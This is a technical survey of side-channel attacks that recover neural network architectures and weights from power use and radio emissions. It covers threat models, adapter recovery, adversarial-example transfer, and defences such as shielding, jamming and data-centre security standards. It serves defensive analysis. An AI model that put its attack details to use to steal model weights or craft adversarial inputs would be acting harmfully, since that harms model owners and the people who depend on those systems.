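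The number of candidates depends on the assumed range of weights. The paper reports 5,106 candidates for magnitudes from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, but the 16-bit format has about 8,500 values in that range. The reported count matches a range from 10⁻⁶ to 1, so the lower limit is probably a misprint.

Assuming that seven weights are known makes the problem much easier. Without that assumption, guessing all eight 16-bit weights at once would mean 2¹²⁸ combinations. Horvath and colleagues propose varying one input and holding the other seven constant, so that those seven add an unknown but fixed 32-bit number to the sum. The attacker then guesses this number together with the varied input's weight, which leaves about 2⁴⁴ combinations, or roughly 20 trillion, for each weight.

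Language models also make it difficult to hold inputs constant. The first layer receives embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that represent the tokens. An attacker can choose the tokens but can't change one number in a list without changing the others. For the same reason, the attacker can't set selected inputs to zero, as the attack on the Orin Nano did. Horvath and colleagues mention using a laser to force values inside the chip, which would require close physical access, but they doubt this would be practical. The alternative is to attack the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores, but Horvath and colleagues could not determine exactly how these units add up their products.

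### From one weight to a whole model

Many papers demonstrate weight recovery on a single 3×3 kernel, which has nine weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a November 2026 paper, is subtitled "Power Analysis for Weight Extraction Is Harder Than You Think". In their survey, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues identify two obstacles to recovering whole models, which are cost and errors that spread from layer to layer.

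Errors in the recovered weights carry over to later layers because the attacker has to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered in earlier ones. In MobileNet, a compact image classifier, each value in the second layer combines 27 terms from the first. If their errors are independent, the variance grows 27-fold, so the typical error is about five times as large. The attacker then uses these inaccurate inputs to predict the next layer's signal, which makes that layer's weights harder to recover.

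To see how much error a network can tolerate, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet stayed above 80% accuracy only if the correlation between the original and noisy weights was at least 0.9995, which corresponds to errors about 3% as large as the spread of the weights. DenseNet-121 tolerated a correlation of 0.997, or errors of about 8%, even though it has more than four times as many layers. Depth is therefore not the only factor, although among three versions of ResNet the deeper ones were more sensitive to noise.

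The survey concludes that existing methods can't recover MobileNet accurately enough, because they are only 99.75% accurate. That figure appears to come from the average weight error of 0.0025 in *CSI NN*, which isn't a correlation, so the comparison is rough. The simulation also gives every weight a small error, whereas an attack on 8-bit integers either finds the exact value, which passes no error to the next layer, or gets it wrong. One wrong weight could spoil many later predictions, but the resulting drop in correlation might also alert the attacker to the mistake.

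According to the survey, most earlier attacks recovered only first-layer weights, except for those on networks with one-bit weights, and researchers had assumed that the weights in the other layers could be recovered too. The survey cites *CSI NN* as an example of this assumption, although Batina and colleagues report accuracies for whole recovered networks in that paper. Nobody has recovered all the weights of a large network in any of these experiments.

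The computing time for the analysis grows in proportion to the number of weights. At BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes per 8-bit weight, the 61,706 parameters of the small digit classifier would take 214 days on one GPU. A billion weights would take about 9,500 years, or nine and a half years on a thousand GPUs. Recording time grows more slowly because the attacker can use the same traces for many weights, though a larger network produces longer traces. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the computing resources to extract all of EfficientNet-B0, which has millions of parameters, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

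Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, makes the search smaller and can give the attacker a little information in advance. Software often scales each block of weights so that the one with the largest magnitude is stored as a value at one end of the available range. Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that an attacker who knows the block size then knows that every block contains such an extreme value, but not which weight has it.

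### Recovering only an adapter

An attacker may not need all the weights. Many developers start from an open model and adapt it to their own task with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They leave each large matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

For a 2048×2048 matrix W and an adapter of rank 16, B is 2048×16 and A is 16×2048. Together they have 2 × 2048 × 16 = 65,536 weights, compared with about 4.2 million in W. An attacker who recognises the base model can download W and then has to recover only the adapter. Horvath and colleagues use this argument to explain why a slow attack could still be a threat.

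This reduces the work by a factor of 64, but at five minutes per weight, this one adapter would still take about seven and a half months on one GPU. A model usually has adapters on many matrices, and with one in each of 16 layers, the total would exceed a million weights. The embeddings still prevent the attacker from choosing the inputs freely, and errors in A would make it harder to recover B. The experiment on Llama targeted the base model's weights, which are public, and didn't test an adapter.

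The argument also holds only if the device stores and computes the adapter separately. A developer can instead calculate W + BA once and install only the result, which avoids the extra multiplications. The device then stores 4.2 million weights that each differ slightly from the public ones, and no small matrices for an attacker to target. Horvath and colleagues don't discuss this case.

Even after merging, the attacker may not need to recover all 4.2 million entries. The difference between the merged matrix and the public one is still BA, which has a rank of at most 16, so 16 of its complete rows and 16 of its complete columns normally determine the rest. These contain 65,280 distinct entries, almost as many as the separate adapter.

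This calculation requires precise values, which rounding may have destroyed. The 16-bit format used for Llama can round a number by up to 0.4%. If the adapter changed a weight by 1%, rounding could distort that change by up to 40%, and it could erase a much smaller change. The attacker would need many more entries to average out these errors.

Knowing the public weight would narrow the search. If the merged value were within 5% of the original, the format would allow only about 13 to 26 candidates instead of 5,106. But these candidates are close together, and the confusion between 0.89 and 0.890625 in *CSI NN* shows that neighbouring values can be hard to separate. An error that small would hardly matter in an ordinary weight, but here the attacker needs the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

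Whether a developer merges the adapter depends partly on the product. A server that offers many adapted versions of one model can keep a single copy of the large matrices and switch between small adapters. On an edge device that does one job, the developer has little reason to keep the adapter separate, although an attacker can reach the device with a probe more easily than a server.

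## What an attacker needs, and what the stolen information is worth

Whether these attacks threaten a particular model depends on who wants it and how close they can get. Security researchers describe this with a threat model, which sets out an attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. The goal might be to copy a network, to fool it or to read its inputs. Access covers how near the attacker can get, how long they can stay there and whether they can choose the network's inputs. The attack on the Jetson Nano's weights, for example, took 11 to 12 days of recording with a probe next to the chip, which someone who owns the device could do without much difficulty but a visitor could not.

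### What the published attacks assume

In their 2024 survey, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues list three capabilities that physical attacks on neural networks share. The attacker can get near a device that has no countermeasures, can record and analyse its power use or emissions, and has an identical profiling device to practise on. Each goal may then require further knowledge:

| Goal | Further knowledge an attack may assume |
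|---|---|
| Architecture | Size and values of the inputs |
| Weights | Size and values of the inputs, the architecture, the hardware's design |
| Inputs | Size of the inputs, the architecture, the weights |

Not every attack needs everything in its row. Of the 12 attacks in the survey that target only the architecture, five assume no knowledge of the inputs. But every attack on weights assumes that the attacker knows the inputs, which most eavesdroppers don't. For example, someone picking up a security camera's emissions from the next building can't know the exact value of each pixel it processes.

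The scheme classes both a probe on the chip and an antenna in the next room as "physical proximity", and it leaves out money and time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research institute that draws on interviews with about 30 experts, includes money and time and sorts attackers into five categories. These range from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The middle category includes both criminal groups and insiders, who have less money and skill than the criminals but much better access.

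### Four attackers

The owner of an edge device meets nearly all the survey's requirements for an attacker. They can open the case, choose the inputs, buy a second device for practice and record for as long as they like. They may not know the architecture, but they can recover it first. The experiments on Jetson boards come closest to this situation, so a company that sells drones or cameras containing a valuable model has the most reason to worry about the model's weights. The owner's main obstacles are computing time and errors that build up from layer to layer.

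An insider with a probe, such as the hospital employee with the ultrasound machine, can get just as close but has less time alone with the device. Xiao and colleagues imagine similar insiders at a car maker and an AI start-up. Recovering an architecture may take only a few recordings, while recovering weights can take millions, so the architecture is the more realistic target. Control of the inputs depends on the insider's job: a technician who runs test scans might have it, but a cleaner would not. The technique is useful to someone who can approach the machine but can't log in to it, since an employee who can already read the model's files doesn't need a probe.

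A neighbour behind a wall may have months to listen but can't touch the computer or choose its inputs. ModelSpy was designed for this kind of attacker. The neighbour doesn't know when the network will run, but can keep recording until it does. They may also not know which graphics card the computer uses, which makes the results less accurate. The usual attack on weights requires knowing the inputs, so it wouldn't work even if the signal were much stronger.

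A data centre's staff have the hardware, spare machines to practise on and plenty of time, and Horváth, Lauret and colleagues count cloud providers among the plausible attackers. A visitor has a few minutes, probably with an escort, in a room full of similar machines. RAND recommends guards and visitor logs even at its second-lowest level of security, and recommends sweeps for unauthorised devices at the next level up. Nobody has published a test of what an antenna in a visitor's bag would pick up in such a room.

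### The claim that a bystander can steal a model

The signal from a single graphics card in a desktop computer can reach a bystander several metres away, even through ordinary walls. Reception is only the first requirement for stealing a model, but this range supports the claim, sometimes made in accounts of long-range attacks, that a bystander could do so in homes and offices. It provides little evidence about server halls.

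The bystander also has to separate the target's signal from other radio emissions. ModelSpy handled most Wi-Fi interference, but an office may have a dozen identical workstations, and none of the long-range experiments had two identical cards running neural networks side by side.

The bystander then has to infer the architecture from the signal. The best evidence that this is possible comes from ModelSpy, which recovered the layers of unfamiliar networks but made mistakes and did not recover the connections between layers. The bystander therefore gets a draft of the architecture that may need many corrections.

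The architecture also has to be secret for stealing it to be worthwhile. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a highly confidential asset, and Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that many leading models are modified versions of common designs, whose owners often keep the details secret. Many other products use a published design unchanged, so an eavesdropper would learn only which design it is. RAND considers an architecture harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can memorise it and many employees need to know it. A later RAND report adds that such design knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An attacker may therefore find it easier to hire an engineer than to intercept a radio signal.

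Finally, the architecture has to be valuable by itself or help the attacker get the weights. This is the weakest part of the claim. A thief with only the architecture still has to pay for training, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has already stolen the weights needs the architecture to run them, but RAND notes that they might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

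Recovering the weights is difficult even when the architecture is known and the measurements are perfect. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the leakage without noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, but needed 5,000 to make an equally accurate copy of an eight-layer image classifier and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, even 200,000 were not enough. Recovering the exact weights would take far more. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces.

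The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that a bystander can get a rough plan of a network running on a nearby desktop computer.

### A test of what the architecture is worth

Xiao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a stolen architecture to make inputs that fool the victim's network. They also suggest, but did not test, using it to find out whether a particular person's data were used to train the network, or to build a better copy by querying the network.

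An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who can't see the victim's weights can train a surrogate model, create examples that fool the surrogate, and hope that they also fool the victim. This tends to work better when the two networks have similar architectures.

The researchers altered pictures with a simple technique called the fast gradient sign method:

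x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the value of a pixel, L is the surrogate's error and ε is the size of the change. For each pixel, the method calculates whether a higher or lower value would increase the error, then changes the value by ε in that direction. The researchers set ε to 0.03, or 3% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

They tested five victim networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 categories. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with different surrogates:

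| Victim | "Ensemble" of surrogates | Best of the four other architectures | Architecture recovered by ModelSpy | Victim's exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17% | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| VGG | 31% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| ResNet-34 | 42% | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| ResNet-101 | 41% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Vision transformer | 24% | 20% | 59% | 59% |

ModelSpy's mistakes mattered little for this purpose, because the recovered architectures worked nearly as well as the exact ones. Xiao and colleagues say they beat the ensemble by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100, but their published success rates give averages of 23.4 and 20.2. The vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, at 35 points. Without it, the CIFAR-10 average calculated from the published rates would be 20.5. Leaving it out makes little difference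 on CIFAR-100.

The comparison with the ensemble is less impressive than it sounds. An ensemble attack normally designs each altered picture to fool several surrogates at once. But for all five victims on both sets of photographs, the ensemble's score is within a percentage point of the average for the five single surrogates. The figures therefore look like what one would expect from an attacker who picked one of the five at random. A true ensemble attack would probably have scored higher.

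The benefit also depends on how unusual the victim is. A ResNet-34 surrogate fooled ResNet-101 as often as the recovered architecture did, so an attacker who guessed the right family would have gained nothing from the radio signal. An attacker who can query the victim could also try several surrogates and keep the best. AlexNet and the vision transformer have no close relative among the other four, and against them the recovered architecture succeeded more than twice as often as the best alternative.

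The researchers tried only one way of altering the pictures. More sophisticated methods often transfer better between architectures, which could make knowing the target's architecture less valuable. An attacker also needs suitable data to train the surrogate, which the emissions don't supply. Changing the pixels of a small photograph is much easier than fooling a moving car with stickers on a road sign, the danger that Xiao and colleagues describe.

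### Other ways to steal a model

RAND asked experts to rate 38 ways of stealing a model's weights on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). These are some of RAND's ratings for each category of attacker:

| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | Major state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
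| Exploiting software that lacks the latest fixes | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching the machine in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Training a copy on the model's answers (distillation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Working out the weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ratings assume the victim is an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief doesn't obtain them. Side channels were among the methods the experts disagreed on most, and the category also includes sound, light and shared caches. The ratings are for large commercial models, so they don't show how much risk a drone maker faces from its own customers. They also predate ModelSpy and the measurements of Llama, though neither recovered weights on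 the scale RAND considered.

An attacker can carry out distillation from anywhere and get a working model, whereas listening yields only a model's design. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it is to work out a model's actual weights from its answers, with some thinking it very easy and others obviously infeasible. Researchers have used this approach, with only ordinary access, to extract one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix.

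RAND reports that many experts think side channels can't leak a large model's full weights, because there are too many weights and the channels carry too little information. It suggests that attackers could instead target the key that decrypts the stored weights. A billion 16-bit weights contain 62.5 million times as much data as a 256-bit key, and researchers have decades of experience in extracting keys. RAND cites one experiment in which researchers extracted a key from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment. The most damaging electromagnetic attack on an AI company might therefore target the key instead of recording a neural network's emissions.

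Spies have used emissions to steal other secrets. RAND describes how the CIA placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the emanations of its cipher machine. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels* describes an embassy whose enciphered traffic carried a faint copy of the original text, and Russian spying on NATO countries through stray signals. None of RAND's real cases of spying through emissions involves an AI model. RAND does mention two leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, but in both cases the model's files appeared online.

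### Side channels in security standards

RAND also defines five security levels, one for each category of attacker, and introduces each protection at the lowest level where the corresponding attack scores above 1. For side channels, that is level four, which is meant to stop most operations by major state agencies. A company at this level protects its stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on emissions, and bans other devices from the area. Level five adds measures such as injected noise and time delays. A company that follows this scheme would deal with stolen passwords and dishonest employees long before it spent money on preventing attacks that use emissions.

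Standards for AI data centres are still at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put several proposals on the agenda of a July 2026 workshop, including a RAND standard for level three and extra requirements for level five. Existing standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified facilities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists hardening AI chips against side channels as a neglected but critical research area. This is consistent with the low ratings from RAND's experts, because a threat can be a low priority for most companies and still deserve research, especially if protection has to be built into chips years in advance.

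### What confidential computing covers

A company that runs its model on someone else's server may rely on confidential computing, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment to keep the server's owner from reading the weights directly from memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step for protecting weights. RAND includes confidential computing at level four, although in mid-2024 it considered the technology not yet ready for production use.

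Confidential computing blocks the easiest route for a dishonest operator, but Kiri and colleagues note that threat models for trusted execution environments normally exclude physical side channels. RAND's level four addresses these attacks by combining confidential computing with guards and controls on emissions. Without those guards and controls, a technician with a probe could still be a threat.

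### Transmitting as well as listening

All the emission-based attacks on neural networks described so far are passive, meaning the attacker only records what the device gives off. An attacker can also transmit a radio signal at a device and record what comes back. *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this attack InjectEave.

InjectEave relies on components such as amplifiers, whose output is not exactly proportional to their input. If v is the voltage going in, the output is roughly

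a₁v + a₂v²

where a₁ and a₂ are constants. When the attacker's signal reaches the component through the device's wiring, v becomes the sum of the secret signal and the injected carrier. Squaring this sum produces the term

2a₂ × secret × carrier

which is the carrier with its strength varying in step with the secret. A graphics card's memory clock produces a similar product, but here the attacker supplies the carrier. They can choose a frequency that the wiring picks up and radiates well, and can increase the power to get a stronger signal back.

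This exposes slow signals that would otherwise hardly leave the device. Yan and colleagues tested 11 household devices, including headphones, telephones, fans and lamps. They recovered intelligible speech from headphones at up to six metres, and at up to 30 metres after a $415 amplifier raised the transmitted power about 160-fold. In another test, they recovered speech through 30 cm of solid concrete from just over a metre away. The range for microphones, whose signals are far weaker, was only about 30 cm.

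Yan and colleagues didn't test a neural network, so their 30-metre range doesn't apply to one. The closest thing they measured was the power use of household devices, at frequencies below 200 Hz. ResNet-101 goes through about 340 steps in a tenth of a second on a fast graphics card, while a 200 Hz signal completes only 20 cycles, far too few to show the steps. However, the audio tests recovered much faster signals, and power converters were among the components that leaked in the laboratory. Yan and colleagues also cite earlier work that used reflected signals to recover cryptographic information from digital devices. Attacking a neural network this way is therefore conceivable, but nobody has shown that it would work better than passive listening. Transmitting also makes an attacker easier to catch, since a defender can monitor for unexpected radio signals.

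Software planted on a computer can also turn its wiring into a transmitter on purpose. RAND lists experiments that sent data by radio from a disk cable and from the connections to a computer's memory. The usual objection that side channels carry too little information is weaker here, because the software can encode the weights directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* uses a standard formula for the maximum rate of such a link:

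C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

If an attacker uses a computer's electromagnetic emissions to transmit a model's weights, the bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio limit the transmission rate. With a bandwidth of 1 MHz and a signal-to-noise ratio of five to one, the limit is about 2.6 million bits a second, enough to send a billion 16-bit weights in less than two hours. A practical transmitter would probably be much slower. The attacker would also have to break into the computer first, so this method is mainly useful for getting data out of a machine with no network connection.

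## Shielding, distance and jamming

An eavesdropper needs the emission to arrive strong enough to stand out from the noise. A defender can prevent this by surrounding the computer with metal, keeping outsiders farther away or transmitting noise, none of which requires changing the chip or its software.

### What a sheet of metal does

Shielding effectiveness (SE) is the amount by which an enclosure weakens the field, in decibels. The trade magazine Interference Technology describes the usual way to measure it, which is to compare the power received without the shield, P₁, and with it, P₂:

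SE = 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂)

At 20 dB, a hundredth of the power gets through. At 100 dB, one ten-billionth does.

Metal reflects most of a radio wave, because the wave drives currents in the surface that send it back. The loss from reflection is roughly

R = 20 log₁₀(377/4Z)

where 377 ohms is the impedance of empty space and Z is the impedance of the metal. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, gives an example in which Z is 0.026 ohms and the loss is 71 dB.

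The metal also absorbs the part of the wave that enters it. The field weakens by 8.7 dB over each skin depth, a distance that depends on the metal and the frequency. MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometres at 800 MHz. A 1 mm sheet is therefore roughly 140 skin depths thick and would absorb about 1,200 dB, far more than anyone could measure.

Lower frequencies penetrate further. If the steel's properties stayed the same, its skin depth at 215 kHz, a typical frequency for a voltage regulator, would be about 0.4 mm, and the same sheet would absorb only about 20 dB. Thin steel therefore blocks emissions from memory clocks much better than those from regulators, although a regulator's field fades faster with distance.

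### Gaps, doors and vents

These figures apply to an unbroken sheet. In a real enclosure, the openings almost always set the limit. A slot interrupts the currents in the metal and radiates like an antenna. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the aperture coupling through a slot or opening* gives an approximation for a narrow slot of length L, up to half a wavelength:

SE = 20 log₁₀(λ/2L)

At 5 GHz the wavelength λ is 60 mm. A slot 3 mm long gives 20 log₁₀(60/6) = 20 dB of shielding, but one 30 mm long gives 20 log₁₀(60/60) = 0 dB, or no protection. The formula doesn't include the thickness of the metal or the width of the slot. Two panels that fail to touch along 30 mm of a seam can leak badly even if the gap is too narrow to see.

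| Slot length | SE at 1.7 GHz | SE at 5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 29.4 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 12.7 mm (half an inch) | 16.8 dB | 7.5 dB |
| 30 mm | 9.4 dB | 0 dB |

Design007 Magazine (2021) recommends that product designers who need 20 dB of shielding keep slots no longer than half an inch. According to the formula, a half-inch slot provides 20 dB only up to about 1.2 GHz. The formula also overestimates the shielding of some boxes, because it describes one slot in a large flat sheet. A closed box can resonate, which strengthens the field inside at certain frequencies and lets more of it out.

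Clemson University's *How important are the apertures in a shielded enclosure?* states that seams and cables usually leak more than vents of a reasonable size. Engineers close seams with gaskets, springy conductive strips that press against the metal on both sides. Each point of contact divides a long slot into shorter ones. Dirt, corrosion or a bent door can break the contact, and regular use wears the gasket down, so a door that technicians open every day needs cleaning and retesting.

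A honeycomb panel lets cooling air through a block of narrow metal tubes instead of an open grille. A wave much longer than twice a tube's width weakens by about 27 dB for each tube width of depth. At 5 GHz, tubes 3 mm wide and 12 mm deep would in theory weaken the signal by nearly 110 dB, compared with 20 dB for a 3 mm slot in a thin sheet. But the tubes restrict airflow and collect dust, so hot equipment may need larger vents or stronger fans.

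A metal wire passing through one of these tubes would carry the signal out. Data can leave on optical fibre, which doesn't conduct. Power has to come in on metal cables, so they need filters where they cross the wall, which pass the low-frequency mains current and block higher-frequency signals. Liquid cooling reduces the need for vents, but metal pipes and the water in them can also conduct signals, so MIRI recommends grounding both to the enclosure.

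MIRI also notes that power filters sold for high-security rooms typically pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. This could matter for neural networks because ResNet-101, for example, runs about 3,400 steps a second on a fast graphics card, slow enough for the changes in its power draw to pass through a filter that blocks only signals above 10 kHz. Power supplies smooth out these changes, and a room full of GPUs would mix them together, so it's unclear whether anyone could identify a network's layers from the power line outside.

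### How much distance is worth

Suppose that an attack works from 6 metres and the defender wants to reduce its range to 0.5 metres. In open space, the shield has to provide

20 log₁₀(6/0.5) = 21.6 dB

By the slot formula, the longest slot that would allow this at 5 GHz is 2.5 mm.

The attacker can make up for part of this loss. An antenna with 10 dB more gain offsets 10 dB of shielding. Averaging N recordings of the same computation improves the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 10 log₁₀ N decibels, or 20 dB for 100 recordings.

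| Attacker's improvement | Gain | Range with 21.6 dB of shielding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 dB | 0.5 m |
| Better antenna | 10 dB | 1.6 m |
| Average of 100 recordings | 20 dB | 5 m |
| Both | 30 dB | 16 m |

Averaging gains the attacker the full 30 dB only if the network repeats exactly the same work and the attacker can line up the recordings. A good shield may make each recording too faint to line up. Even so, 20 dB is a thin margin against a patient attacker. With 100 dB of shielding, an attacker six metres away who had gained the full 30 dB would still be 70 dB short.

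An operator can also use distance instead of metal. The zone about 100 feet across that the US Army's Signal Corps recommended in the 1940s would keep strangers about 15 metres from a machine at its centre, where the signal would be 8 dB weaker than at six metres. Matching the 21.6 dB shield would take 72 metres, which is feasible for a data centre with its own grounds but not for an office that shares a wall with another company.

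When Horvath and colleagues measured the RTX 4090, one million traces recorded at 25 cm gave better results than two million recorded at one metre through glass. The extra distance weakens the signal by about 12 dB in open space, while doubling the number of traces recovers at most 3 dB.

### Jamming

A jammer raises the noise around the emission without changing the emission itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming and decoy computations as defences against ModelSpy. KAIST calls the team's proposals "realistic protection methods" in its press release, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna*, but the ModelSpy paper doesn't report a test of a purpose-built jammer.

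The closest thing to a test of jamming is an experiment with a Wi-Fi access point. From a metre away, the access point lowered ModelSpy's layer accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and its hyperparameter accuracy by 7.7, but it made little difference from two metres. ModelSpy still labelled most moments correctly, so a nearby access point is a weak defence.

A jammer tuned to the recorded frequencies could disrupt the attack considerably more than the Wi-Fi access point did, and with less power. ModelSpy recorded a band 8 MHz wide around 5 GHz, but the access point's channel was centred on 5.18 GHz, so the recording missed nearly all of the Wi-Fi signal. The interference probably came from stray power outside the channel or from overloading the receiver. An attacker with a better filter might therefore remove most of the access point's effect.

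Choosing a frequency to jam is difficult because the leak extends at least from 5 to 6 GHz. An attacker can record any 8 MHz slice of that range, so the defender has to jam all 125 slices, which takes 21 dB more power than jamming one at the same strength. The emissions near 1.7 GHz that other researchers used would need a separate jammer.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer could disrupt Wi-Fi, which also uses much of the range between 5 and 6 GHz. In the United States, federal law prohibits deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, and many other countries have similar rules, so a company can't simply broadcast noise throughout its offices.

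A jammer is harder to filter out when it sits next to the graphics card, because its noise fades with distance at about the same rate as the emission and a directional antenna can't easily separate the two. An attacker can point the antenna away from a jammer across the room.

The noise also has to be unpredictable. A filter can remove a steady tone, and an attacker who knows the jammer's waveform can subtract it. MIRI cites a demonstration in which ordinary radios suppressed known jamming noise by 39 dB. Averaging reduces even random noise, although the attacker needs 100 times as many recordings for every 20 dB the jammer adds.

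MIRI proposes putting the jammer inside a metal enclosure with the servers. The metal protects radios outside from the jammer's noise, which may ease the legal problem, though MIRI doesn't examine the law. Any signal that escapes through a gap is mixed with that noise.

### TEMPEST rules and shielded rooms

Governments have protected their own equipment in these ways for decades, but only some of their rules are public. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says the document setting out the US TEMPEST requirements is classified and certification is extremely expensive for private companies. It also mentions ZONE, a cheaper and somewhat less secure standard. Zoning matches equipment to its surroundings, so a computer with stronger emissions may be acceptable deep inside a guarded site, where distance and walls provide part of the protection.

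NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994), which the agency released after a freedom-of-information appeal, requires 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, people often cite this specification when building SCIFs, the secure rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle sensitive intelligence. But a separate directive, ICD 705, governs SCIFs.

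A room that follows ICD 705 won't necessarily block radio signals. According to In Compliance Magazine, builders have to change the general design substantially to reach the NSA's shielding figures, with metal on all six sides, a high-performance door, electrical filters and careful treatment of every pipe or cable that passes through the wall. A TEMPEST specialist decides how much shielding each SCIF needs. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-232A* also calls for a survey first, and says that only certain facilities are expected to need a complete shield.

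To test a shielded room, engineers place a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. They check the seams, doors, filters and air ducts, where leaks are most likely. The best time to test is before the interior finishes go on, because later repairs mean tearing out the finishes. A test at this stage is a poor guide to how well the door will seal after years of use.

### Guidance and costs for AI data centres

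The most detailed public proposal for AI comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies. It wants those companies to be able to reach RAND's fifth and highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), concentrates on measures that companies must plan years in advance, including shielded buildings.

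The draft applies parts of ICD 705 to every room with network access to a protected model. Each room needs radio shielding, as well as dedicated power conditioning to prevent power-line analysis. It can't contain wireless devices, and it can have windows only if safety codes require them. Inside the room, the systems that handle the protected weights also go into shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106.

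Thiergart and colleagues leave open which TEMPEST zone the rooms should belong to and whether the racks need the full NSA specification or something weaker. They also ask whether certification by a company's own security officer, which the draft allows, means much. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop included a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 that covers emissions from leading AI data centres.

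*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from the same month, leaves buildings and physical infrastructure to a separate project. General security standards offer little detailed guidance. APC Technology Group's *Electromagnetic Security* reports that the European Union's NIS2 directive doesn't mention radio shielding and that guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets no performance criteria for emissions. APC sells shielding, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

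Public cost figures are scarce. The Security Industry Association (2026) mentions a "significant price tag" for meeting ICD 705 but gives no amount. It says that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their secure areas were critical. MIRI estimates $35,000 to $150,000 in parts for a group of eight AI racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. The raw steel for the walls would cost less than $450, and power filters would probably be the largest expense.

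MIRI's estimate assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections, and nobody has built the design. The design also has a different purpose, to stop a data centre's owner from secretly sending data past international inspectors, so MIRI accepts leaks of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to send. But the 308 hyperparameters that describe MobileNet V2's architecture, at ten bits each, would take less than a second, so a limit low enough to protect a model's weights can still expose its architecture.

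Bastille, which sells radio-monitoring equipment, reports that a panel it hosted judged that blocking radio signals from a data centre would be too expensive and likely to fail over time, because seals degrade and utilities need holes in the walls. Shielding does need maintenance, but enclosing a few racks is a much smaller job than enclosing a building. The panel preferred to monitor for unauthorised wireless signals. Monitoring can detect a hidden transmitter, but not someone who only listens.

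### Whether metal would solve the problem

Horvath and colleagues write in *Kraken* that metallic shielding "would solve the leakage problem in the far-field" without changing the computation. The physics supports this for a well-built enclosure, but they didn't test one. The closest experiments used ordinary computer cases, which have vents, seams and unfiltered cables.

MIRI cites one such experiment, BitJabber, in which software transmitted data by varying a computer's memory activity. The signal had a range of about three metres with a metal case and more than eight metres with a glass-sided one. If range depended only on signal strength in open space, the metal case provided at least 8.5 dB more protection than the glass-sided one. That helps but is far from sufficient. An all-metal case also failed to hide the graphics cards that Zhan and colleagues tested.

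Even modest shielding might defeat the equipment used for ModelSpy, since the attack failed when the antenna was moved from five metres to seven, a loss of only about 3 dB. A direct test would repeat the attack with the computer inside enclosures of known shielding effectiveness, and would also try better antennas and averaged recordings. Until someone publishes such a test, the case for shielding rests on well-understood physics and experience with other electronics.

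Shielding does not protect a device from someone who can open it. The owner of a camera or drone can unscrew the shield and put a probe next to the chip, as researchers did after removing the heat sinks from edge devices. A switch that erases the model when the case opens would make this harder, but an owner can buy several devices and use some to learn how to get around the switch.

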